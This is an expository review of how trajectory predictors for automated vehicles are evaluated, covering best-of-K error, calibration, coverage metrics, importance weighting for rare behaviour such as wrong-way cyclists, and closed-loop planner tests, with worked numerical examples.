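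Best-of-K error alone is a poor guide to a predictor's probabilities. If predictors list their futures, A and B list the same two paths and get the same score. If they draw futures at random, B scores better even in real traffic. With six draws, A has a 74% chance of drawing no turn, and its average best-of-six final error is 0.22 m, compared with 0.09 m for B. A predictor minimises this error by giving turns a probability of 36% with six draws and 46% with 20, although only 5% of cyclists turn. Similarly, Thiede and Brahma proved that for smooth distributions and many draws, the best strategy is approximately to predict the square root of the true distribution, which spreads the predictions too widely. Their one-dimensional simulation with 256 draws agreed.

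Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022) tested a hand-made predictor that uses a pedestrian's last velocity to generate 20 evenly spread paths. It matched or beat leading models on best-of-20 error, and only a count of collisions between predicted paths revealed its weakness. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) concludes that a score for several predicted futures should take the whole predicted distribution into account.

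A predictor is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it predicts a 5% chance of a turn in 400 cases, about 20 of those cyclists should turn, and anything from 12 to 28 would be consistent with good calibration. In a synthetic set where half the cyclists turn, A would look badly calibrated even though its odds are right, so this check needs realistic proportions or the weights described above. It also doesn't replace the other scores, because a predictor that gives every cyclist the city-wide average chance of turning can be well calibrated without distinguishing one rider from another.

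Wang and colleagues note that calibration has had far less attention than uncertainty estimation. They conclude that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new ones. Calibration therefore most needs checking on unusual trajectories, where there is the least data to check it. Developers can often reduce calibration error with a correction after training. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) used this method to reduce the calibration errors of two simple models, which were already below 10%. But a correction learned from ordinary traffic may not suit unusual traffic.

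Well-calibrated probabilities for predicted futures don't guarantee good estimates of collision risk. In simulated towns, *CoSel* (2026), a driving system that shares information between vehicles and roadside sensors, had a calibration error of about 0.01 for the probabilities of its predicted futures and about 0.075 for collision risk. When it used detections from both the vehicle and the roadside sensors, paths with a predicted risk of 65% led to contact in 46% of cases.

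### Checking simulated failures against reality

All these scores depend on assumptions about what real road users do, and a tester can check some of those assumptions against recordings. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) describes software that takes a failure found in simulation, written as a program in Scenic, the language used in the tests of LaneGCN, and searches a labelled dataset for real scenes that match it. The tester can then run the predictor on those scenes to see whether it fails there too.

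To find a match, the software first pairs the road users in the program with those in the recording. It then checks whether the program allows their starting positions and their behaviour at every step. For example, one program has a car change lane when it comes within a random distance, between 1 and 15 m, of a stopped car. A recorded car 10 m behind the stopped one matches whether it stays in its lane or changes, because the program allows both. A match therefore confirms that real traffic has produced such a scene, but not that the simulator produces it at the right rate.

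Kim and colleagues tested the search on four scenarios with five nuScenes videos each. It gave the right answer for 16 of the 20 videos, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and nine for Claude 3.5, two general models from 2024 that watched the videos. All four mistakes were in the two scenarios with turning cars. The researchers traced them to wrong behaviour labels, which a behaviour prediction model had produced. In one case, the labels had a car switching from turning left to turning right, while the video showed it only turning left. A tester who uses the search to check a predictor therefore relies on another predictor, which may have trouble with the same manoeuvres. For turns, it would be safer to derive the labels from the complete recorded path, which shows the turn without any need for prediction.

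The experiment tested only whether the search finds the right scenes. Kim and colleagues did not run a driving component on the matches to see whether a simulated failure occurred again. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the scene may be unrealistic or just rare. The software also slows sharply as scenes become more crowded. With eight road users, there are up to 40,320 ways to pair them, and the search exceeded its ten-second limit.

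Liu and colleagues re-enacted two generated scenes with a real vehicle on a closed road, running each scene 15 times. Their system, ScenGE, uses a language model to invent a dangerous road user from traffic rules, driving-test questions and a list of typical pre-crash situations. It then adjusts the paths of surrounding vehicles so that they block the ego vehicle's view or its way out. In one of the re-enacted scenes, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of the 15 runs. In the other, a scooter accelerates towards the vehicle as it turns left, and the vehicle failed to change its path in nine of the 15 runs. The vehicle failed this often even though the researchers had made the scenes easier for safety reasons, for example by limiting its speed.

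Liu and colleagues conclude that their scenes reveal physical risks and not just faults of the simulation. The runs support that for this vehicle, since the failures happened on a real road with real sensors. But with so few runs, the true failure rates could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and from 32% to 84% for the scooter. They did not identify the vehicle or report how it handled an ordinary pedestrian or left turn on the same road. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the generated scenes were especially difficult or the vehicle generally drove poorly.

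The runs are also weak evidence about a predictor because they tested the whole vehicle. A pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle has no history for a predictor to work with, so that failure may come from late detection, the planner's lack of a cautious rule, or slow braking. The scooter is a better test of prediction if the vehicle could see it approaching, but even then the predictor may have been right and the planner may not have used the forecast. To separate these causes, a tester could save the predictor's output during each run and compare it with the scooter's measured path. The tester could also replay the run with exact positions in place of the vehicle's own measurements. Any remaining error would come from the predictor or the way it scored an unlikely movement.

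## How much unusual behaviour a synthetic test set covers

A predictor may handle every fair and realistic trajectory in a test set and still fail on the road in a situation the set left out. For example, if the set contains no cyclist riding the wrong way down a one-way street, it doesn't test how the predictor handles one. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset contains all the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible where a system is meant to operate. Nobody has a complete list of these, so every published coverage figure compares the test set with a substitute for that list.

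Testers tend to use different substitutes for a direct measure of coverage, depending on where their trajectories come from. A tester who samples latent codes can report how much of the latent space the samples fill. A simulated cyclist has a probability assigned to each behaviour, so the tester can calculate how often each one occurs. Recordings also show how often common behaviours occur, but they contain few rare ones. An adversarial search provides no measure of coverage and may find the same failure repeatedly. Whatever the source, a tester can also compare the trajectories with a written list of behaviours.

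### A list of causes

*Space, Time, and Interaction*, by Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, has the most detailed list of corner cases for trajectories. It defines a corner case as a trajectory that is highly relevant but mostly very rare and anomalous. Relevance depends mainly on the task, but also on other road users, the surroundings and the traffic rules. For example, a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes is a corner case for someone training a pedestrian predictor, but she hardly matters to an automated vehicle until it is close. Rarity also depends on context, because a dataset may contain many people kneeling but nobody kneeling in the road.

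The taxonomy sorts corner cases by their origin and by the data an observer needs to recognise them. To classify origins, it uses one model for both people and automated vehicles. In this model, a road user perceives the scene, decides what to do based on their goals and how much risk they accept, and carries out the decision with a body or vehicle. Knowledge, attention and the environment affect every step. The table gives the taxonomy's examples for seven origins.

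| Origin | Trajectory alone | Trajectory and other road users | Trajectory and environment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Emergency stop after noticing too late that the car ahead is slowing | Near miss with crossing traffic that the driver overlooked | Wrong way down a one-way street after missing a sign | Taking someone's right of way after missing a sign |
| Decision | Driving fast into a sharp bend | Near miss while merging under time pressure | Driving through a puddle that hides a large hole | Misunderstanding who goes first at a complex junction |
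| Goals and risk tolerance | Starting at full throttle | Tailgating | Cutting a corner | Taking someone's right of way on purpose |
| Execution | Stalling the engine | Nearly hitting the car ahead by braking too weakly | Scraping an obstacle while parking | Rolling too far into a junction while giving way |
| Body or vehicle | Burst tyre | Nearly hitting the car ahead after a brake failure | Near collision because the headlights fail | Failing to give way because a broken windscreen hides the other vehicle |
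| Knowledge | Driving fast into a bend that is sharper than expected | Taking a pedestrian who looks away to be giving way | U-turn where overtaking is forbidden | Taking a slow approach to a junction as a sign of giving way |
| Environment | Hitting a fallen tree | Near collision after skidding on ice | Aquaplaning off the road | Failing to give way because something blocks the view |

Three more categories bring these 28 to 31: lapses of attention or a shortage of computing power, errors in recording a trajectory, and errors in the map data, such as a missing priority sign.

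If a method generates only one road user's path, as Soft Brownian Offset does, a tester can recognise only the seven categories in the first column. With a map and the traffic rules, the tester can also recognise the seven in the third column. The other 14 require at least one more road user. For example, a cyclist alone on the road can't tailgate or take anyone's right of way. The tester could place the generated cyclist in a recorded scene, but the recorded drivers would not react to the cyclist.

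Even the behaviours in the first column are harder to cover than they look. An observer can recognise an emergency stop from the braking alone, but a model can predict it only if its input also shows the car ahead slowing down. Without that car, the test would penalise the model for missing a stop it had no information to predict.

The origins are even harder to use as a checklist for trajectories. A driver who misjudges a bend and a driver who doesn't know about it may take the same path, but the table puts them in separate categories. Rösch and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who has only the trajectory and its surroundings often can't identify faults of knowledge or attention, and they advise assigning such cases to the step where the fault shows. Without the knowledge and attention origins, 26 categories remain for sorting a dataset. Causes can also combine, as when a driver blinded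 by low sun fails to give way, and the researchers suggest giving such a case more than one category.

The researchers applied the taxonomy to three events. Two came from the simulator CARLA, where one person drove using only the output of an image-recognition network and another took over when the driving became dangerous. In the first, an oncoming car cut a corner at speed and caused a crash, which they classified under goals and risk tolerance. In the second, a bus stopped to let a cyclist pass, and a car beside the bus hit the cyclist, whom its driver could not have seen. They attributed this crash to the driver's decision, because a careful driver allows for people hidden behind a bus. The third event was an illegal U-turn in 13 hours of camera recordings from a junction in Braunschweig. They found it by marking the entrance and exit of the junction and looking for a path that crossed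 both marks. They did not count how many of the 31 categories the recordings contain, so the taxonomy has not yet produced a coverage figure.

### Turning a list into a percentage

A list becomes a measure once the tester decides how many examples of each item are enough. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, combine scenario categories, such as a car cutting in, with tags, such as a truck nearby. They ask for at least $n$ examples of each combination:

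$$\mathrm{Coverage}(n) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{all combinations}}\ \min\Big(1,\ \frac{N}{n}\Big).$$

$N$ is the number of recorded scenarios with a given combination of category and tag. Because of the minimum, thousands of examples of one combination cannot make up for the lack of another.

They tried this on drone recordings of German motorways, using 180 combinations of ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% when they required ten examples of each combination. If the requirement rises to 100 examples, the counts they publish give a coverage of about 97%, although nine combinations fall short and the rarest has only 12 examples. A tester interested in unusual behaviour should look at those nine, which the single percentage barely reflects. The 100% figure also includes no cyclists, because the recordings show motorways and no tag refers to cyclists.

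De Gelder and colleagues follow an earlier proposal that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be reachable in practice. Kilometres driven don't meet this requirement because they have no upper limit, and the number of failures found doesn't because nobody knows the total. But a measure can also reach 100% too easily. At least one of the ten categories applied at about 75% of the moments in the recordings. Adding an eleventh category for driving with no vehicle ahead raises this to 100% without any new recordings. The researchers warn that a category as broad as driving on a motorway would have the same effect.

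Comparing a synthetic set with recordings is more useful than a percentage alone because it shows testers what to simulate next. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe each moment in traffic as a network showing which road users are following, driving beside or facing each other. They searched 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA and 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2 for 18 typical arrangements. A car pulling out of the lane ahead at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones, or about six scenes. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of the recorded scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. However, the comparison shows only gaps relative to ordinary recorded traffic, and the 18 arrangements covered only 62% of the road users in the two sets.

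### Filling a space of parameters

A tester can also describe each test by a few numbers and check how much of their range the tests fill. The Scenario Coverage Index in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the ranges of two speeds, an angle, a distance and a time into bins. The paper treats a value near 1 as evidence that the tests explore the relevant combinations, but that doesn't follow if the tester checks each quantity separately. With ten bins per quantity, ten tests can fill every bin, because each test fills one bin per quantity. Even 1,000 tests can reach at most 1% of the 100,000 combinations of bins.

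*Towards Reliable AI* (2023) reduces the features of its test scenarios to a two-dimensional map, draws a boundary around everything that could occur, and calculates the share of the enclosed area that the tests fill. It found large empty regions. Filled regions on such a map are less informative than empty ones, because reducing many features to two dimensions can place very different scenarios at the same point.

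With a VAE, testers can measure coverage in the latent space. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) divides the range of each latent number into $k$ sections of equal probability and requires at least one test in every combination of sections. The Kassel VAE has two latent numbers, so five sections each would give 25 cells. If the codes of recorded rides follow the standard normal distribution, each cell holds 4% of them. It would then take about 95 randomly picked ordinary rides, on average, to fill all 25 cells, so a tester could report 100% coverage without testing any unusual rides.

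The outermost sections don't help much because, with five sections, they begin only 0.84 standard deviations from the centre and have no outer edge. A fairly ordinary ride at 0.9 standard deviations fills the same cell as one at 5, where the decoder may well generate a path through a building. A tester could add cells beyond the recorded codes, but would then have to check separately that the rides in them are possible.

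Larger latent spaces, by contrast, have too many cells to cover fully. In the 20-dimensional space of the sine-wave experiment, dividing each number's range into three sections gives about 3.5 billion cells. Covering every pair of numbers instead of every full combination reduces this to 1,710 cells, but misses behaviour that depends on three or more numbers at once.

### Covering the recordings

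Researchers who evaluate generative models use the word coverage for something else. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed a measure that draws a ball round each recorded sample, large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest recorded neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated sample. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) writes it as

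$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big\{\exists\, j:\ \hat\xi^{(j)}\in \mathcal B\big(\xi^{(i)},\,\mathrm{NND}_k(\xi^{(i)})\big)\big\},$$

where $\xi^{(i)}$ are the recorded samples, $\hat\xi^{(j)}$ the generated ones, and $\mathrm{NND}_k$ the distance to the $k$-th neighbour.

A generator scores well on this measure by reproducing the recordings. If 20 of 1,000 recorded cyclists turn left, a generator that never produces a left turn can still score 98% by matching the other 980. A generated ride unlike anything recorded adds nothing to the score.

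A lone unusual recording is the easiest to cover. Suppose the data contains one wrong-way cyclist and $k$ is 5. The ball around this ride extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour and contains four ordinary rides, so a generated copy of any of those four counts as covering the wrong-way cyclist. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) limits the size of the balls, among other changes, to fix a related fault in density, a companion measure that out-of-distribution samples in the real data can inflate. A tester could apply the same limit to coverage or score the unusual recordings separately.

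### Behaviour that the encoder never saw

Filling the latent space does not show that a test set covers behaviour missing from the VAE's training data. If no recorded cyclist rode the wrong way, the decoder was never trained to reconstruct such a ride, and no region of the space represents one. The encoder would still produce a code for a wrong-way ride. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how an image-recognition network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, which it calls feature collapse. If that happened to a wrong-way ride, its code would fall in a cell that ordinary rides already fill, and the tester would count the behaviour as covered.

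An autoencoder can also place unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) fed data that looked nothing like digits to autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. Autoencoders with few latent dimensions often rebuilt something that resembled a digit, but the codes were not always close to those of real digits, and their positions depended on the network's design. So neither a filled cell nor an empty one is reliable evidence about behaviour outside the training data.

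De Gelder and colleagues distinguish between covering everything relevant in the driving data and covering everything relevant in the conditions for which the vehicle is designed. Measures based on a latent space can address only the first kind of coverage. A tester can get some evidence about the second by taking unusual rides recorded elsewhere and searching the latent space for the code whose decoded path comes closest to each. If the closest path is still several metres off, the generator can't produce that ride, however many samples the tester draws.

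The systematic review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that clusters of scenarios represent the scenario space well only if the features that describe the scenarios are complete. If those features leave out the permitted direction of travel, the program can't separate a wrong-way cyclist from other cyclists, however many clusters it forms.

### High coverage with useless tests

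A coverage score can also rise when the added tests prove nothing. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions a tester requested from a simulator, the conditions the simulator produced, and the conditions that appear in at least one plausible, non-duplicate run. If the tester asks for a pedestrian on a rainy night and gets a dry road with cars, the request doesn't count as covered.

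They applied this to 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, of which they classed 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop at a break in the map. They then compared ways of choosing 100 of the events. Choosing for coverage alone gave the highest coverage score, 0.243, but 58 of the 100 events were artefacts or otherwise invalid, and only 17 were valid failures of the driving system. Their own method, which also considered danger, realism, repetition and artefacts, chose 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with a coverage of 0.229.

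The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the researchers judged the result using the same artefact labels that the method penalises. In their check of 141 events, the labels identified every artefact correctly, but exact agreement over all categories was only 41%, mostly because of disagreement about what counts as a duplicate. Still, a gain of about 0.014 in coverage is not worth 58 useless tests, and a tester who reported only the coverage score would not notice the problem.

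### How often each behaviour occurs

Neither a list of tested behaviours nor a well-covered space of trajectories shows how much each failure matters in traffic. That also depends on exposure, which is how often each behaviour occurs. Suppose one cyclist in 10,000 rides the wrong way, but wrong-way cyclists make up half of a test set of 1,000 rides. If the predictor fails on 20% of them and on nobody else, it fails 100 tests, a raw failure rate of 10%. Weighted by exposure, the failure rate is 0.002%, or one ride in 50,000.

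Importance weighting, the method used earlier for a test set with too many left turns, corrects for the composition of the set. With $p(x)$ as the share of a kind of ride in traffic and $q(x)$ as its share of the test set, the weighted failure rate is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the predictor fails on test $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

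| Cyclists | Share of traffic | Share of test set | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.02 |
| All others | 99.99% | 50% | 1.9998 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 0.02 failures in 1,000 tests, or one in 50,000. A developer deciding what to fix needs the 20% rate, because a predictor that misses one wrong-way cyclist in five has a clear weakness. The weighted rate is for estimating how often the predictor fails on the road. A fleet that meets a million cyclists a day would have about 20 failures a day at that rate.

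Overrepresenting wrong-way cyclists greatly reduces the testing needed. Estimating a failure rate of one in 50,000 to within about 10% would take some five million rides from ordinary traffic. If wrong-way cyclists make up half the test set, about 900 rides are enough, provided that the one-in-10,000 figure is right and no other riders cause failures.

The second condition is hard to establish. Each of the 500 other cyclists has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate by one in 500, which is 100 times the contribution of all the wrong-way failures. Seeing no failure among those 500 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. To show that ordinary cyclists cause failures less often than one in 50,000, the tester would need about 150,000 ordinary rides without a failure. Weighting therefore greatly reduces the number of rides needed to measure a known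 weakness, but leaves the number needed to rule out unknown ones almost unchanged.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) was an early use of the idea for driving. It argues that nobody can prove an automated vehicle "correct", because it's unclear whether, for example, a vehicle that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck has acted correctly. It instead proposes estimating the probability, under standard traffic conditions, that a safety measure such as the time to collision falls below a threshold. This estimate depends on the model of standard traffic, just as the weights depend on the estimated share of each kind of ride.

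### Why rare events stay expensive

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main difficulty is the combination of rare events with a very large number of variables. Most data contains almost no information about the events that matter. As a predictor improves, its remaining failures become rarer, which leaves even less to learn from. They estimate that common cases outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one in many perception tasks, while the usual methods for rebalancing training data handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. In a 2022 preprint of the article, they estimate that vehicles as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles per fatal crash.

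The preprint also cites a result that the variance of importance-sampling estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Liu and Feng, this is why many existing methods handle only short scenes with few moving road users.

Suppose each scene has ten independent features, such as rain or a cyclist without lights, and each occurs in 10% of real traffic but 50% of the tests. If each test is weighted by how often its combination of features occurs in traffic divided by how often it occurs in the tests, the average squared weight is $2(0.9^2+0.1^2)=1.64$ for one feature and $1.64^{10}$, or about 141, for ten. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of tests by this figure gives the number of randomly drawn scenes that would be equally informative about overall traffic. By this rule, 10,000 tests are about as informative as 71 random scenes with ten features, and less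 informative than one random scene with 20.

A tester can avoid this by changing only one or two features at a time and leaving the rest as they are in traffic. But combinations of several rare features then stay rare in the test set, and some researchers use "corner case" to mean such combinations.

### What zero failures prove

When a predictor passes every test, a simple calculation limits how bad it can be. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

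$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is below one in 1,000 with about 95% confidence. A predictor with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time.

The calculated limit applies only to the source of the test rides. Drawing the 3,000 rides as they occur in traffic gives a limit for traffic, but generating them with Soft Brownian Offset gives a limit only for rides generated with those settings at that junction, and nobody knows how often such rides occur on the road.

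A random sample of real traffic gives a valid limit on the overall failure rate but guarantees little about rare behaviour. If one cyclist in 10,000 rides the wrong way, a sample of 3,000 cyclists has a 74% chance of including none. The predictor could fail on every wrong-way cyclist and still have an overall failure rate below one in 1,000. The tester therefore needs a separate set of wrong-way rides. If 300 realistic ones produce no failure, the failure rate for that group is below 1%, and the group adds less than one failure per million cyclists to the overall rate.

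The tests also need to be independent. Varying 30 recorded rides a hundred times each produces 3,000 tests, but these may give little more information than the 30 rides alone, and 30 passes are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. The limit on the failure rate also doesn't hold if a developer corrects the predictor after each failure and repeats the same tests until it passes, because the predictor has then adapted to those tests.

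### Deciding when to stop

Cui and colleagues propose stopping when new tests add hardly any coverage and reveal no new kinds of valid failure, and the estimated failure rate has a narrow margin of uncertainty. In one of their pools, this happened after 66 tests, compared with 109 when they chose tests for coverage alone. The rule avoids unnecessary tests, but it detects only that the generator has run out of new behaviour. A simulator that produces few kinds of behaviour reaches that point sooner, so stopping early is not evidence that the tests cover everything that happens on real roads.

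Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported no established method for deciding whether their scenarios are comprehensive or realistic enough. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with practitioners, found only one study that addressed the completeness of tests for end-to-end driving systems. That study picks recorded examples of manoeuvres such as lane changes and generates plausible variations of them. The practitioners thought it highly relevant, but how to set a coverage target remained unresolved.

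De Gelder and colleagues mention another kind of measure, which estimates how many types of scenario the testing has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, shows how this can work. Suppose a camera at a junction records 200 unusual rides in a month, a tester sorts them into types, and ten of the types occur only once. The chance that the next unusual ride belongs to a type not yet on the list is about 10 in 200, or 5%. If 1% of cyclists do something unusual, about one cyclist in 2,000 does something that no type on the list describes. That is five times as many as ride the wrong way in the earlier example, and a test set built from the list contains none of this behaviour.

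## What prediction errors say about the safety of the vehicle

Even a test set that covered every kind of unusual ride would measure only the prediction error in metres. Whether an error leads to a collision also depends on where the vehicle is, how its planner uses the forecast and how other road users respond. Some researchers therefore want to test the predictor together with a planner, or the whole vehicle, and count collisions. Others prefer to test the predictor alone, because a collision doesn't show which component caused it.

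### The same error with and without a collision

In the first worked example, the cyclist turns left but the model predicts that they will ride straight on, and after 2 seconds the predicted position is wrong by 6.0 m. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in the cyclist's original direction. When the turn begins, the front of the car is 8.5 m behind the cyclist, and the centre of its lane is 3.3 m to the left of the cyclist's line. If the car relies on the prediction and keeps its speed, its front and the cyclist reach the same point after 1.5 seconds.

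If the car's lane is 3.3 m to the right instead, the cyclist rides away from it. A perfect forecast would not have changed what the car did, but the ADE and FDE are the same as before. The error is also 6.0 m if the predictor expects a left turn and the cyclist rides straight on.

| Forecast | What the cyclist does | Car's lane | FDE | Result if the car relies on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
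| Straight on | Turns left | Left of the cyclist | 6.0 m | Collision |
| Straight on | Turns left | Right of the cyclist | 6.0 m | No effect |
| Left turn | Rides straight on | Left of the cyclist | 6.0 m | Needless hard braking |
| Left turn | Rides straight on | Right of the cyclist | 6.0 m | No effect |

The timing of the error matters too. The car needs 6.25 m to stop when it brakes at 8 m/s². If it starts braking half a second after the turn begins, it stops about 2.5 m short of the place where the cyclist enters its path, but if it starts after one second, it stops in the cyclist's path. The forecast therefore has to change while the cyclist is less than 0.4 m from the predicted line. The final error of 6.0 m is measured half a second after the collision.

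### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues call for measures that separate harmless errors from hazardous ones and penalise the hazardous ones more heavily. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, proposed one way to do this. They start from a planning cost $c$, a number that rises when the vehicle leaves the centre of its lane, steers or brakes hard, or comes close to another road user. A program chooses the weights of these terms so that the paths human drivers took have a low cost. It then calculates how strongly the cost changes when the predicted position of road user $a$ changes. This sensitivity, $g_a$, determines how much the prediction error for that road user counts:

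$$\text{weighted ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} f(g_a)\,\mathrm{ADE}_a ,$$

where $N$ is the number of road users and $f$ is a function that the tester chooses.

In one simulated example, another road user approaches the vehicle head-on. Two predictions have the same ADE of 0.075 and the same FDE of 0.15, but one veers into the vehicle's path and the other veers away. Their sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true path. Ivanovic and Pavone used the weight

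$$f = 1 + \max(0,\ g_{\text{predicted}} - g_{\text{true}}),$$

which is 1.33 for the first prediction and 1 for the second. On recorded city traffic, they found that the most likely path from Trajectron++ was most accurate for the vehicles that influenced the plan most. An ordinary average would not have shown this.

However, this weight doesn't work for the turning cyclist. The forecast keeps the cyclist well to the side of the car, so its sensitivity is low. The true path runs in front of the car, so its sensitivity is high. Subtracting the true path's sensitivity from the forecast's gives a negative number, which the maximum replaces with zero, so the weight is 1. The error that causes a collision therefore counts no more than the harmless one, and only false alarms get extra weight. Using the absolute difference would fix this. With sensitivities of 0.21 for the forecast and 0.90 for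 the true path, the weight would be 1.69.

Another method, Planning KL Divergence, runs a planner twice, once with the output of an object detector and once with the true positions, and measures how much the two plans differ. The score can reflect both misses and false alarms, because either can change the plan. Ivanovic and Pavone object that the score depends on the planner. If it gets worse, a developer can't tell whether the detector has become less accurate or the planner handles a certain kind of error badly.

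### Predictors that drive

Neither measure lets the vehicle act on its forecasts. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) let the vehicle do so, using eight predictors and two planners in a simulator of dense city traffic. They scored each predictor on fixed recordings from the simulator, then had the vehicle drive 50 short routes using its forecasts. Their measure of driving combined speed, smoothness and the share of time that the vehicle spent within 1 m of another road user.

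ADE on the fixed recordings did not correlate significantly with driving performance, but ADE measured during the drives correlated strongly with it. The researchers attribute the difference to what they call the dynamics gap. Each predictor makes the vehicle move differently, other road users respond, and the predictor ends up in situations that the recordings don't contain. They calculate that this gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with one planner and 70.3% with the other. By the same calculation, allowing for several possible futures accounts for another 70% with the first planner, so the percentages add up to well over 100% and can't be read as shares of a whole. The dynamics gap was the largest factor they measured, but its exact share is unclear.

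Computing time also affected the scores. A constant-velocity prediction takes about a millisecond, while the neural network LaneGCN takes 24. When the more sophisticated planner had to run in real time, it scored 0.753 with constant-velocity predictions and 0.637 with LaneGCN's. When it had 30 times as long, constant velocity still gave a slightly higher score, 0.761 against 0.742. The constant-velocity predictor misses every left turn, so its good result suggests that few of these drives depended on predicting one.

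*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 scenes from the nuPlan dataset in which foresight should matter more, because the vehicle and another road user were heading for the same point and would have arrived within 3 seconds of each other. It combines each predictor with each of two planners. One planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. The other makes separate plans for different possible futures but keeps the first moments of all the plans identical, so that it can choose between them later. The table shows minADE on recordings similar to the training data, the collision rate and nuPlan's driving score, which runs from 0 to 1.

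| Predictor | minADE | Collisions, one-path planner | Collisions, several-path planner | Score, one-path planner | Score, several-path planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 14% | 8% | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% | 0.697 | 0.850 |
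| Simple physics | 2.2–3.9 m | 18% | 4% | 0.697 | 0.748 |

MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, ranked fifth of six learned predictors on recordings but gave the best driving with the several-path planner. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that beyond a certain accuracy, further gains don't necessarily improve driving. The collision rates are weak evidence for any ranking, though, because they come from only 50 scenes, so MTR's 8% is four collisions and MTR-Mini's 2% is one.

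The row for perfect predictions is more informative. The vehicle with the one-path planner had six collisions even when the planner was given everyone else's exact future movements, so a better predictor could not have prevented them. A tester who runs the same scenes with perfect predictions can separate these collisions from those that a better forecast might avoid.

This works only because the other road users in the experiment replay their recorded movements, whatever the vehicle does. If they reacted, their paths would depend on what the vehicle did next, and there would be no single true path to give to the planner. The survey by Wang, Lavoie and colleagues recommends predictors that forecast how others would respond to each of the vehicle's possible plans.

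Even in the selected scenes, the several-path planner coped with average errors of up to about 1.3 m, so differences of a few centimetres between leading predictors are unlikely to affect it much. The error on the turning cyclist is far outside that range, at 2.8 m after only 2 seconds. The results are an argument against tuning a predictor to the average error, but not against testing it on rare cases with large errors.

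Displacement error and collision rate can even move in opposite directions, as they did in *ControlledShifts* when the researchers deleted road users.

### Closed-loop tests of rare interactions

Tests that concentrate on rare interactions are small. The long-tail set of InterPlan, a benchmark for planners, has 80 scenarios. A planner that passed all 80 could still fail in up to 3.7% of similar scenarios. If one planner passes 60 and another passes 52, the difference could easily be due to chance. The pass rates on such a test don't estimate how often a planner would fail on the road unless the tester weights the scenarios by how often they occur in traffic.

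Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, used nuPlan and InterPlan to test a planner that had trained against deliberately hostile traffic. They began with a learned traffic model that works much like *UniMotion* and retrained it to make the planner fail. Only a few road users in each scene may attack. To find out how much attacker $i$ contributes, the program runs the scene again with that road user behaving normally:

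$$\Delta_i = U(\text{all attackers except } i) - U(\text{all attackers}),$$

where $U$ is the planner's score for progress and safety. If the planner scores 0.8 without the second attacker and 0.3 with both, the second attacker gets a credit of 0.5. The planner then trains against these attackers, with a limit on how far it may depart from its original behaviour, so that it doesn't become too timid for normal traffic. Nie and colleagues report competitive results in both ordinary and rare scenarios.

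The test is fairer than one in which the planner faces the same attackers it trained against. The attackers can make only the movements in the traffic model's vocabulary, so they are more plausible than attackers found by a search that moves positions freely, but they can't perform a swerve that the vocabulary lacks.

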